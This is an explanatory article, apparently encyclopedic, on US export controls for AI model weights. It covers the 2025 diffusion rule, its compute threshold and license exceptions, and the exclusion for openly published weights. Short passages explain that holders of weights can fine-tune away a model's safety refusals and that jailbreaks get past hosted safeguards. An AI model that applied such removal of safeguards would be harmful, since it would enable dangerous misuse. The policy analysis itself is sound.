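# Export controls on AI model weights: can law keep frontier models withheld?

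## What are model weights, and how can export law reach them?

Export controls on AI model weights are legal limits on sending the numerical values an AI system learns in training abroad or giving them to a foreign person. The United States adopted such a control in January 2025, when the Commerce Department issued a rule covering the weights of the most heavily trained models that developers had kept private. The department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In June 2026 it used a different export power to make the AI developer Anthropic shut off two models already in public use, and in November 2026 it formally removed the control on weights. These events raise the question of whether law can keep weights private when they would be dangerous in the wrong hands and a company's own restraint might not be enough.

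### What the weights are

Model weights are the numbers an AI model ends up with after training. A model begins as a program that lays out a long series of mathematical operations with adjustable numbers in them. Before training, those numbers carry no information and the program's output is close to meaningless. The developer then runs large quantities of data through the program while an optimization algorithm scores the output and adjusts the numbers to improve it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, gives this account in its January 2025 rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS added that outsiders can often look up or reverse-engineer a model's design and supporting code. These are of little use to them without the weights.

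In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) describes model weights as billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run their own copy of the model. Producing a frontier model's weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for several months or more, but the finished weights can be copied like any other file. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

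A leak of weights is worse than a leak of hardware because diverted weights, unlike chips, can be copied as many times as storage allows. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued on this basis that even one diversion could give a terrorist group permanent use of everything the model can do.

### Open, closed and hosted models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, explains that the label overstates their openness. Many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. They can still run and alter it, which is what matters for misuse. A developer may attach a license forbidding certain uses, but enforcement is weak. Meta's license terms prohibited military use,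 and Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

A closed-weight model has weights that its developer has not published. Most people use such models in hosted form, through an app or a programming interface, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Hosting a model is separate from withholding its weights. A cloud company can host an open-weight model that is also free to download, and a developer can keep a closed-weight model solely for internal use.

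### Why custody of the weights matters for misuse

A developer can put safeguards around a model or inside it. The safeguards around it include filters that screen what users type and what the model returns, monitoring for signs of attack, and bans on accounts that break the rules. These all run as separate software on the host's servers. Someone who runs a copy of the weights elsewhere has no reason to install that software.

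A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests. This behavior is stored in the weights, so it is copied with them, but anyone who has the file can train the model to stop refusing. The usual method is fine-tuning, which changes the weights by training the model further on new examples. Özcan and colleagues judge the cost and effort to be minimal. They also cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting the model for a harmless purpose.

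Safeguards on hosted models also fail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that probably no provider can yet make a model fully resistant to "jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The company's fallback was to monitor for successful attacks and shut them down, and to keep customer data for 30 days to study how jailbreaks worked. Both measures depend on having custody of the weights. A host that finds a hole can patch it, ban the user, or take the model offline the same evening. Once others have downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of these things to their copies, because nobody can recall a downloaded file. The case for keeping weights in custody therefore requires only that a host can keep repairing its safeguards, even if they are not very good.

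### How US export control works

The governing statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), directs the President to control the export of "items" subject to US jurisdiction. The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter defines an item as a commodity, software or technology. Technology includes information, in tangible or intangible form, that someone needs to develop, produce or use an item, so the statute covers more than physical goods.

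Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4812. Authority of the President*, controls apply whether a transfer follows from a purchase order, a voluntary decision or an arrangement inside one company. They therefore cover a developer that gives its weights away or moves them to its own data center in another country.

BIS turns the statute into working rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which deal mainly with "dual-use" items, meaning those with both civilian and military or similar applications. An exporter works through them roughly in this order:

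1. Do the regulations cover the item at all? According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover nearly everything in the United States and nearly everything of US origin wherever it now is. Published information and software fall outside. Coverage alone does not mean that the exporter needs a license.
2. Is the item on the Commerce Control List? Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. An item that the regulations cover but the list omits gets the label EAR99, and exporters can send most EAR99 items to most places freely.
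3. Does this particular export need a license, which is BIS's permission to go ahead? The answer turns on the list entry, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.
4. If so, does a license exception apply? An exception is a standing permission for exports that meet stated conditions, with no application needed. The exception in the eCFR's *§ 740.13 Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)*, for instance, lets companies send bug fixes and mass-market software abroad.

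Model weights have no list entry of their own today. The January 2025 rule, often called the diffusion rule, created one, 4E091, for certain closed-weight models. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that BIS deleted that entry in November 2026.

US export controls can also cover items made abroad, through a foreign direct product rule. If a foreign plant relies on equipment derived from specified US technology, the rule can cover what the plant produces, even if the product never enters the United States. The equipment must be a "major component" of the plant, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as equipment essential to producing the item. For AI, the plant is a data center, the equipment is its chips and servers, and the product is a file of weights. The diffusion rule used this analogy in a provision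 aimed at foreign developers who train models on chips that embody US technology.

An is-informed letter, by contrast, applies to one company. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024), BIS tells the company that specified items now need a license for specified recipients, destinations or activities, and the company must get the authorization the letter describes. BIS gives no public notice and takes no comments, and the item need not have been controlled before. BIS sent such letters to chip companies in 2022, ahead of its public October 7 rule on sales to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government does not publish the letters,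 and it ties the power to activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The breadth of that link matters a good deal for AI, because a letter is the only tool discussed here that could restrict a model's weights immediately, without a new list entry.

### One file, four events

Suppose a developer in California holds the only copy of a closed-weight model, and an export control applies to the weights, through either a list entry or a letter.

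An engineer who copies the file from the United States to a rented server in Singapore has clearly exported it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* counts any transmission out of the United States "in any manner", so an upload is as much an export as a shipment. The remaining questions are whether that destination and recipient require a license and whether an exception applies. ECRA also covers sending the file on from Singapore to a third country (a "reexport") and passing it to a new user within Singapore (an "in-country transfer").

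A deemed export is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a researcher in California who is an Indian citizen on a work visa opens a model's weights file, that may count as an export to India, even though the file has not left the country. US citizens, green-card holders and certain protected groups such as refugees are not foreign persons for this purpose.

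The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and it is not obvious whether a file of weights is more like a compiled program or a technical blueprint. BIS settled this in 2025 by listing weights as technology, while exempting people who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in certain partner countries. The rule also requires a "release". The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.15 Release* covers inspection that reveals technology, spoken or written exchanges, and releases caused by using access information, such as a password. A researcher who can download the weights is therefore much more likely to fall under the rule than a colleague who only types questions into the running model.

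When a customer in Brazil queries a model in California through its programming interface, the weights stay in California and only text crosses the border. Rozenshtein doubts that such remote use is an export under the current regulations, though an answer containing controlled technical information might arguably be an export itself. The diffusion rule put no new restrictions on this kind of access.

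Finally, the developer posts the file on a public website. This makes it available in every country at once, the widest export possible in the ordinary sense, but the regulations may not count it as an export. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software falls outside the EAR once it is available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, and posting it on an open website is one of the listed ways to make it available. The remaining question is whether the law reaches the act of publishing itself.

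That exclusion already has exceptions. The same section keeps some published encryption software under control, along with files ready to drive a machine that makes gun parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states that its scope rules mark how far it has exercised its legal authority, which may extend further. BIS could try to add an exception for weights, though a court might strike it down.

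### What "withholding" can mean

"Withholding" a model can refer to three different decisions by its developer: not to publish the weights, not to transfer them abroad, or not to give outsiders any access, even through an app.

Withholding weights, in the strict sense, means keeping them from being published or transferred. A company that keeps a closed-weight model in its own data center in Japan has transferred the weights without publishing them. But a company can do neither and still have a successful hosted product, such as a chatbot that runs on servers in Virginia and is used by millions of people around the world every day. Cutting off access is a much more drastic step, because legitimate users lose the model along with the dangerous ones.

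Export law was built to stop transfers abroad, and it is well suited to stopping transfers of weights. It has little power over publication while the exclusion for published material stands, and its power over access to hosted models is disputed. The June 2026 order to Anthropic nonetheless restricted access, barring foreign nationals from two hosted models whose weights had not been published. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

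## What did the January 2025 rule control?

The January 2025 rule controlled where the weights of the most heavily trained closed-weight models could go and who could receive them. Unlike the June 2026 order to Anthropic, it let people abroad use those models through apps and programming interfaces. Days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its officials that month not to enforce it, so companies never had to comply.

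Most of the rule dealt with AI chips. It capped the computing power that most countries could import through 2027, largely exempted 18 close partners, and kept the existing restrictions on China. The chip limits would make it harder for hostile states to train their own frontier models, and the control on weights would make it harder for them to obtain finished ones.

### Why the government wanted it

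The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) started from harms that US intelligence agencies expected advanced models to make easier. In a February 2024 threat assessment, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence named military and intelligence uses, weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance. BIS gave the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data, which could supply laboratory protocols and troubleshooting help to people without the training to make such weapons themselves.

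These were mainly predictions about models that did not yet exist or had not yet been released. BIS conceded that models below its threshold had already shown worrying abilities, but it expected the next generation to lower the barriers significantly. It based this expectation on the judgment of technical experts across the government and published no test results.

BIS's second concern was theft and diversion. It thought that storing weights outside the United States added some risk, even when the recipient was a vetted company in an allied country with good export controls. It pointed to reports that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries where no controls applied. Model weights are files, so they would be much easier to move than chips.

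The third reason was to gain time. BIS expected powerful models to keep appearing from foreign sources, and it considered controls on anything behind the frontier useless. It therefore aimed to slow the spread of each new generation's weights long enough for people to study the risks and develop safety measures. The chip quotas give an idea of how much time BIS had in mind. For vetted data center operators outside the partner countries, it set them about 12 months, or one generation, behind what it thought a frontier developer would need.

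The rule's license requirement for model weights applied to every country, with a broad exception for companies from friendly countries. BIS included the exception because foreign companies might find valuable uses that American ones would miss, and because US developers might need copies of their models abroad to serve foreign customers well.

### The threshold and how to count toward it

The new list entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the "parameters" of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more "operations". Parameters meant any values the model learned in training, or its weights. Operations meant the mathematical operations used in pre-training and all later training, such as fine-tuning, but not those used to collect and clean the data.

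BIS used training compute as a stand-in for a model's ability. It argued that, for a given model design, more compute generally produces a better model. Compute is also a practical measure for a regulator because developers budget it before training, so they know in advance whether a model will be covered. BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations because the weights of models trained with less compute were already on servers around the world, where a new control could not reach them. It said it would consider better measures of ability if they appeared.

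The Bureau of Industry and Security included a short derivation of the usual estimate in its technical notes. Take a single layer of a neural network with N weights:

1. Running one piece of data forward through the layer takes N multiplications and N additions, or 2N operations.
2. Working backward to find out how each weight should change takes about twice as much, or 4N.
3. One piece of training data therefore costs 6N operations, and a data set of D pieces costs 6 × N × D.

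For a language model, the pieces of data are tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model with one trillion parameters reaches the threshold when 6 × 10^12 × D equals 10^26, so D is about 16.7 trillion tokens. A model with half as many parameters would need twice as many tokens.

This estimate is good enough to show whether a model is anywhere near the threshold, but it can be far off for some designs. It assumes a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for every token, while many large models use only a fraction of theirs. A trillion-parameter model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. Two models with the same file size can therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

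The estimate also leaves out operations that do not depend on the number of weights. Language models compare the tokens in a passage with one another, and the number of operations this takes rises with the length of the passage. The legal definition covered every step of training, so a developer that trained on very long documents would have had to add these operations to the total.

Later training creates a larger gap, because people often apply the formula only to the pre-training data, while the rule counted all operations up to the finished model. A developer that spent 9 × 10^25 operations on pre-training would have reached the threshold by spending another 10^25 on fine-tuning or on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training reinforces the successful ones.

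BIS also anticipated that developers would train models on text generated by other models. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data from one other model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it.

Suppose a developer trains model A with 9 × 10^25 operations and keeps its weights private. It then spends 3 × 10^25 operations training a smaller model B, half of them on text that A generated. Model A stays below the threshold. Because A's operations count toward B's total, that total is at least 1.2 × 10^26, and the control covers B but not the larger model A. Counting A's operations closed a loophole that would have let a developer pass much of a large model's ability to a small one that needed no license.

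The count excluded the computing power a model uses to answer questions, even though some models give much better answers when they can work on a problem for longer. BIS's measure therefore gave only a rough idea of a model's abilities and was a poor guide to its dangers. A small model that specialized in biology could seriously worry a weapons expert and still fall far below the 10^26 threshold.

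The entry did not cover models whose weights had been published, or closed models no more capable than the best published one, even if they were above the threshold.

### How many models crossed the line

No publicly known model was above the threshold when the rule came out. The research group Epoch AI believes the first to cross it was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025 (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). In its list of large models, Epoch AI puts Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 operations and two leading models of the previous year, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, at about 3.8 × 10^25 each. Developers may well have had larger models in training or private testing in January 2025, since Grok-3 came out only a month later.

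Such models are no longer rare. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027, or roughly 10 if investment stalled and 80 if it boomed. It counted only notable, publicly announced models, and it counted versions built on the same training run as one model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with 90% confidence. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the computing power behind notable models has risen about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The threshold, which BIS set just above the models then on the market, would therefore probably cover a few dozen models today.

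An exact count of training compute is hard to get because it depends on parameter counts and data set sizes, which developers increasingly keep to themselves, as Stanford HAI also notes. Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from a model's test scores instead. When it tried this on models whose training compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It considers the method unsuitable for models that do extra computation while answering.

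Epoch estimates the training compute of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 operations, but the likely range runs from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so it cannot say for certain whether the model crossed the rule's threshold, though Anthropic presumably can. BIS would have depended heavily on figures that only the developers had.

### The license requirement

A developer needed a license for every export, reexport or in-country transfer of a covered model's weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security applied this requirement even when the destination was one of the closest US allies. It wanted the power to examine any risky transfer and attach conditions to the others.

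The exemption from the deemed-export requirement covered only the permanent regular employees of US and partner-country companies. A developer in San Francisco could therefore let a Chinese or Indian researcher on its permanent staff work with the weights without a BIS license under this entry.

The partner list included the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS said it had chosen places whose governments took steps to stop diversion and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. Many friendly countries were not on the list, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland.

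BIS planned to approve most applications for partners (a presumption of approval) and refuse most others (a presumption of denial). An applicant can overcome a presumption of denial only by giving BIS a good reason.

The document is less clear about how different applications would be treated. In one part of the preamble, the explanation that precedes the regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it would presume denial for every application involving weights. A few pages later it said it would presume approval for the listed destinations and denial for the rest. The regulation itself based its presumption of denial on the recipient's headquarters instead of the destination. The presumption applied to recipients that were headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, outside the listed places. The regulation contained no presumption of approval for weights.

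The regulation is the part with legal force, and the law firm Perkins Coie, in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, also reads the presumption of denial as depending on where a company is headquartered. The difference matters when an American company wants to store its own weights in a country off the list.

### License Exception AIA

Most transfers by US developers to their own facilities would never have reached this stage. The rule created License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization, or AIA, the only exception open to weights under the entry. The wording was still in the regulations in August 2026, in eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*. A transfer of weights qualified if it met three conditions:

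- The recipient, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters in the United States or a partner country.
- The recipient was located outside Macau and outside Country Group D:5, a list of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China.
- The facility storing the weights met three sets of security requirements.

Some summaries of the exception focus on the exporter instead of the recipient. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes it as covering exports by companies from the United States and its partners. In the eCFR text, the location of the recipient's headquarters determines whether the exception applies. The two descriptions agree when a company sends weights to its own data center, but they differ when an American developer wants to send its weights to an Indian customer.

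Companies using the exception to ship chips had to get a signed certificate from the buyer and, for large orders, send it to BIS. Neither step applied to weights. A developer would have decided for itself whether a transfer qualified and kept records in case BIS asked. BIS had justified its worldwide license requirement partly by the need to examine risky transfers, but under this exception it might not have known a transfer had taken place.

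### Security for weights stored abroad

The security requirements were the most specific part of the control. The Bureau of Industry and Security took them from guidelines it had written for foreign data centers that wanted large numbers of chips, and it gave companies until January 15, 2026 to meet them.

The first set dealt with the building and its computer systems. The data center had to follow the federal government's main catalog of security controls at a level consistent with FedRAMP High, the government's strictest standard level for cloud services. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The rooms with the main servers could not have windows. The operator needed either a 24-hour roving guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.

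The second set dealt with the weights. Operators had to store them on devices that held no other organization's data. They also had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights and limit its outgoing data rate to what legitimate use required. If the weights could still leak out within six months at that rate, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined programming interface secured against extraction.

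Under the six-month test, most commercial chatbots would have had to meet the stricter standard. Sending a one-terabyte file of weights over six months requires only about 63 kilobytes per second, and many home internet connections are more than a hundred times faster. If each user receives text at around 200 bytes per second, a little over 300 simultaneous users would together reach that rate.

The third set dealt with people. The operator had to vet anyone with unescorted access, run a program to detect insider threats, and exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another arms-embargoed country. People who had worked for companies from those countries needed extra checks.

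All three sets were aimed at theft. Apart from requiring the operator to keep records of use, they would have done little about a customer who persuaded a hosted model to help with something dangerous. The exception also set no security standard for weights that stayed in the United States, because storing them there was not an export. A thief who sent those weights abroad would have broken the law, but a developer could have protected a copy in Virginia much less securely than the rule required for a copy in Norway. This was a considerable gap, since the control's main purpose was to keep weights from being stolen.

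### Weights trained abroad and foreign-owned customers

The foreign direct product rule for weights kept developers from avoiding the control by training in another country. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's text, it applied whenever the weights were trained on advanced chips or servers subject to US export controls, wherever the weights were going.

Suppose an Indian company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in Mumbai on such chips and keeps the weights private. It needs no license to leave the weights where they are. To give them to another Indian company in Delhi, it needs a US license, and BIS starts from a presumption of denial. The rule would still apply if the company fine-tuned the model on uncontrolled chips or quantized it (stored each weight with less precision to shrink the file).

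BIS defended this reach by arguing that nobody could train a model with more than 10^26 operations without advanced chips and related equipment, and that many foreign developers used chips made with US technology. The provision did not cover a model trained entirely on equipment outside US jurisdiction. It was also difficult to enforce, because BIS can inspect a shipment at an American port but has no comparable opportunity when one foreign company hands another a hard drive.

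Foreign-owned companies inside the United States posed a different problem. A California subsidiary of an Indian company might rent chips from an American cloud provider, train a model on them and receive the weights without anything leaving the country. It could then send them to its parent in a few hours.

The Bureau of Industry and Security set out a "red flag" for cloud providers, a warning sign that a company should ask questions before going ahead. It applied when a provider helped train a model above the threshold for a customer that was headquartered, or whose parent was headquartered, outside the partner countries. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. If so, the provider had to apply for any required license or tell the customer to get one. A provider that ignored the red flag could have been accused of aiding an illegal export.

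The red flag did not forbid the training run. BIS was stricter about cloud services that used chips exported under License Exception AIA. Buyers of those chips had to promise not to rent them to companies from outside the partner countries for training such models unless BIS agreed. The same Indian company would therefore have found it easier to train its model in California than in Britain.

### Four cases

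Take a US developer with a closed-weight model trained on 2 × 10^26 operations and more capable than any published model.

If the developer copies the weights to its own data center near London, this is an export, and the worldwide license requirement applies. But under License Exception AIA, the developer needs no license if the data center meets the three sets of security requirements, because the recipient is an American company and Britain is not under a US arms embargo. The exception does not apply if the developer gives the weights to the London office of an Indian company. Although the office is in a partner country, its parent is headquartered outside those countries, so the developer needs a license, and BIS presumes that it should be denied.

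**Storing the weights in a country off the partner list.** Now the developer copies the file to its own data center in Poland. The answer is the same as for Britain. The exception depends on where the recipient has its headquarters and allows any destination except arms-embargoed countries and Macau, so an American company can use it in Poland on the same security terms. A Polish company would need a license for a copy and would probably not get one, although Poland is a NATO ally.

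The partner list could still matter to the American developer if its Polish data center failed the security requirements, because the developer would then have to apply for a license. According to the preamble, BIS would presume denial because Poland is not a listed destination, but the regulation contains no such presumption here, because the recipient is American.

**Transferring weights to China.** License Exception AIA is not available, whoever receives the weights. If the recipient is a Chinese company, or its subsidiary in London or Singapore, the developer needs a license and BIS presumes denial. If the recipient is the developer's own data center in Shanghai, the preamble and the regulation again conflict, since the destination is not on the list but the company is American. BIS would probably not have approved that application, because it wrote the rule largely to keep frontier weights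 out of China.

The January 2025 rule let developers serve foreign customers through an interface without a license, because the weights did not move. A hospital in Brazil, for example, could send questions to a model running in Virginia and get answers back. The Bureau of Industry and Security left this access uncontrolled because it wanted people around the world to keep benefiting from the most advanced models while the weights stayed in secure places.

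The hospital could even have the developer fine-tune the model on the hospital's records, as long as the altered weights stayed on the developer's servers. But the developer would need a license to send the hospital a copy to run in São Paulo, and BIS would review the application under a presumption of denial.

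## Could a developer still publish its weights under the rule?

Yes. The January 2025 rule restricted transfers of weights that a developer was keeping secret, but it let the developer decide whether to keep them secret. A developer needed a license to send a covered model's weights to a hospital in São Paulo, but it could post the same file on a public website without asking BIS, and the hospital could download it there.

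This was deliberate. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security said its policy was to allow publication without a license. Foreign developers could also publish without one. The Indian company could put its weights online without a US license, even though it needed one to transfer them from Mumbai to Delhi.

### The exclusion for published material

The exclusion is much older than any control on AI. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) contains official questions and answers for exporters, including one about a researcher who plans to publish a paper in a foreign journal. The researcher needs no license to send it, because the planned publication will make the results public. The answer changes if an employer or sponsor has restricted publication. By the same reasoning, an upload that makes weights public for the first time needs no license, even though the weights were secret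 until then.

Material counts as published only if people are allowed to pass it on, but they can be required to pay for it, since the eCFR includes subscriptions that anyone can buy. A license that forbids users to share the file therefore probably prevents a model from counting as published. A license that forbids military use, like Meta's, probably doesn't, because it restricts what people do with the file, not whom they share it with.

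This definition made it harder for a cautious developer to share a covered model's weights with a few people than to publish them for everyone. Suppose a developer wanted to give the weights to a dozen vetted researchers at an Indian university before deciding whether to release the model. It needed a license because the weights were unpublished, and BIS applied a presumption of denial. Posting the weights publicly required no license. The regulations do treat some material sent to researchers as published, but only if the sender intends to make it public later, so a developer that wanted to share the weights only with those researchers could not use this provision.

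The exclusion has narrowed over time. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) lists only one exception to it, for encryption software, and BIS later added another for gun-making files. BIS did not add one for weights in 2025, and such an exception might have faced a free-speech challenge.

### The 2024 report on open weights

BIS supported its decision not to restrict open weights by citing *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from another Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). President Biden had ordered the study in October 2023. NTIA received 332 public comments and published the report in July 2024, about six months before the rule.

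NTIA looked for "marginal" risks and benefits, meaning those that open weights add to what already exists. A risk counted only if it passed three tests:

- It is greater with open weights than with the same kind of model kept closed.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines.
- Future releases would add to the risk from models that people can already download.

The agency found too little evidence by this standard either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It wrote in 2024 that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It thought future models might, especially if developers trained them on confidential data or made them much better at multi-step reasoning.

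NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models and prepare to act. It suggested that if a person with a specialized master's degree could use a model to make a weapon, and could buy the materials from a specialist supplier with no legal restrictions, officials should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials.

NTIA recognized that this plan has a timing problem. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, so they may prove a model is dangerous only after its release, when a restriction can no longer do much. The agency proposed using closed models as an early warning. Officials would test the best closed models and estimate how long open ones would take to catch up, a period the agency called the "policymaking runway". It also admitted that the government still lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

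The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) determined that, "for now", the benefits of open weights outweighed the marginal risks. This went further than the NTIA report it cited, in which NTIA said it could not tell which were greater. BIS listed the benefits but did not try to measure them, and it promised to keep watching the risks.

### A threshold that rose with each better open model

Publication also affected models that stayed closed. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download, so it excluded closed models that had fallen behind the best open one. The preamble describes these as "less powerful" models. The binding note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation uses training compute instead, in three steps:

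1. Identify the most advanced published model, using a combination of common benchmarks.
2. Estimate how many operations the most efficient published methods would need to train a model equally capable.
3. Exclude every closed model trained with fewer operations than that.

Suppose someone publishes a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, it becomes the best open model, and published methods would need the same number of operations to match it. The threshold then effectively triples, and the control no longer covers closed models trained with less than 3 × 10^26 operations. A developer that needed a license the day before to export a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations to China would no longer need one under this entry.

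The new threshold equals the compute others would need to match the published model using published methods, even if its developer used more or less. If the developer trained the model wastefully and others could match it with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold rises only to 1.5 × 10^26. It rises to 5 × 10^26 if the developer used secret techniques and others would need that many operations to match the model without them.

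BIS also provided that this threshold should not fall as training methods improve, so that developers could rely on it. It could therefore only rise. The definition of publication does not depend on who publishes or where, so a release by a company in Paris or Hangzhou could have loosened the control for every developer of closed models, including those in California. Such a release was a realistic prospect, as Stanford HAI calls Chinese open-weight models unavoidable in the global AI market.

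The compute test only loosely fit BIS's reasoning about theft. BIS said that closed developers had private techniques that got more capability out of the same compute. A closed model trained with such techniques on 2.5 × 10^26 operations could be much more capable than the open model in the example, and well worth stealing, yet the control would no longer cover it.

The mismatch could also run the other way. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek's open models V3 and R1 reached cutting-edge performance with limited compute. If published methods could match such a model with less than 10^26 operations, its release would not lift controls on any closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, even one that performed worse.

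Developers could not look the number up, but they could classify their own models by relying on BIS guidance or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, if those had been issued, or ask BIS for a ruling. To keep the exclusion workable, the government would have had to continually reassess which open model was best and what it would take to reproduce it.

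Publishing one model could also remove another from the control, because of the rules on generated training data. In the earlier example, the training operations of the secret model A counted toward the smaller model B and pushed it over the threshold. If the developer published A, those operations would no longer count. B's total would be its own 3 × 10^25 operations plus those A used to write the training text, so B would probably fall outside the control too.

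### Fine-tuned versions of open models

People who download an open model often train it further and keep the result private. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not want them to need licenses for ordinary adaptation, so it excluded these versions unless the extra training was large. The regulation set the limit on extra training at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the result of the threshold calculation above, whichever was higher. The preamble gives the fixed amount as 2 × 10^25, but the regulation has legal force.

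The two limits are equal when the calculated number is 10^26. Below that, the fixed amount applies, and above it the percentage does. After the 3 × 10^26 release in the example, a company could add up to 7.5 × 10^25 operations to an open model and keep the result outside the control.

Suppose instead that the best open model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, and that published methods would need as many to match it. A company downloads the model and trains it for another 2 × 10^25 operations. The total, 1.1 × 10^26, is over the ordinary threshold, but the additional training is small enough for the exclusion. If it adds 3 × 10^25 operations, the control applies until the company publishes the weights.

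The fixed amount of compute alone is about two-thirds of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4o, so the allowance left room for much more than adjusting a model's tone or teaching it a company's terminology.

### The case for the exemption

A license requirement for files that are already public would burden people who obey the law and do little to stop anyone else. NTIA cites the French company Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral model through BitTorrent, a system that passes files directly between users so that no single party controls them. This is a good reason to exempt models that are already public, but not to exempt a first publication, because until then the developer has the only copies.

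The benefits to research apply to new releases as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security mentioned small groups that study model safety and defenses against cyberattacks, and small companies that had built leading translation apps on open models. Few of them could train a large model themselves. Meta expected to have 350,000 NVIDIA H100 chips by the end of 2024, while leading universities had hundreds, according to NTIA. Open weights also let a hospital or bank run a model on its own machines without sending confidential data to an outside company.

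A related argument for publishing weights is that it increases competition. If only a few companies control the best models, everybody who builds on AI depends on their prices and terms. Just Security counts at least 100,000 models built on Meta's Llama series. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that open models encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they use, though NVIDIA has an obvious interest, since it sells chips used to run these models. NTIA was more reserved. It expected open weights to help companies that build applications more than those competing at the frontier, and noted that researchers would still need computing power and training data.

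BIS also relied on its judgment in January 2025 that the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones. Of its reasons, this was the most likely to become outdated. Withers (2024) had suggested in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, a submission from a Washington think tank, that rising costs and growing secrecy might put open models further behind. But Özcan and colleagues find that open models now catch up within a few months.

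Politics probably also played a part. Just Security links the exemption to the backlash against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that covered open models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

### The widest route stayed open

The obvious criticism is that the exemption undercut BIS's own reason for strict licensing, which was the harm that could follow if a single terrorist group got the weights. Publication makes them available to every such group. If the danger was serious enough to keep the weights from a company in Poland, it is hard to see why the developer alone should decide whether to publish them.

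In January 2025, the leading American companies had little wish to publish their frontier models' weights. The weights are valuable property, and BIS found that companies held the most advanced ones closely. A defender of the rule could point to this reluctance, but a company can change its commercial strategy without any change in the law. Stanford HAI reports that the Chinese company Baidu had pursued a closed strategy before it began publishing the weights of some of its flagship models.

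Others object that export control is the wrong tool for open models. Just Security argues that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would destroy most of the value of openness, and that determined foreign users could still get the file through theft or a middleman. The control would also do nothing about misuse inside the United States. These are strong objections to a rule that lets Americans download a model but tries to keep foreigners out.

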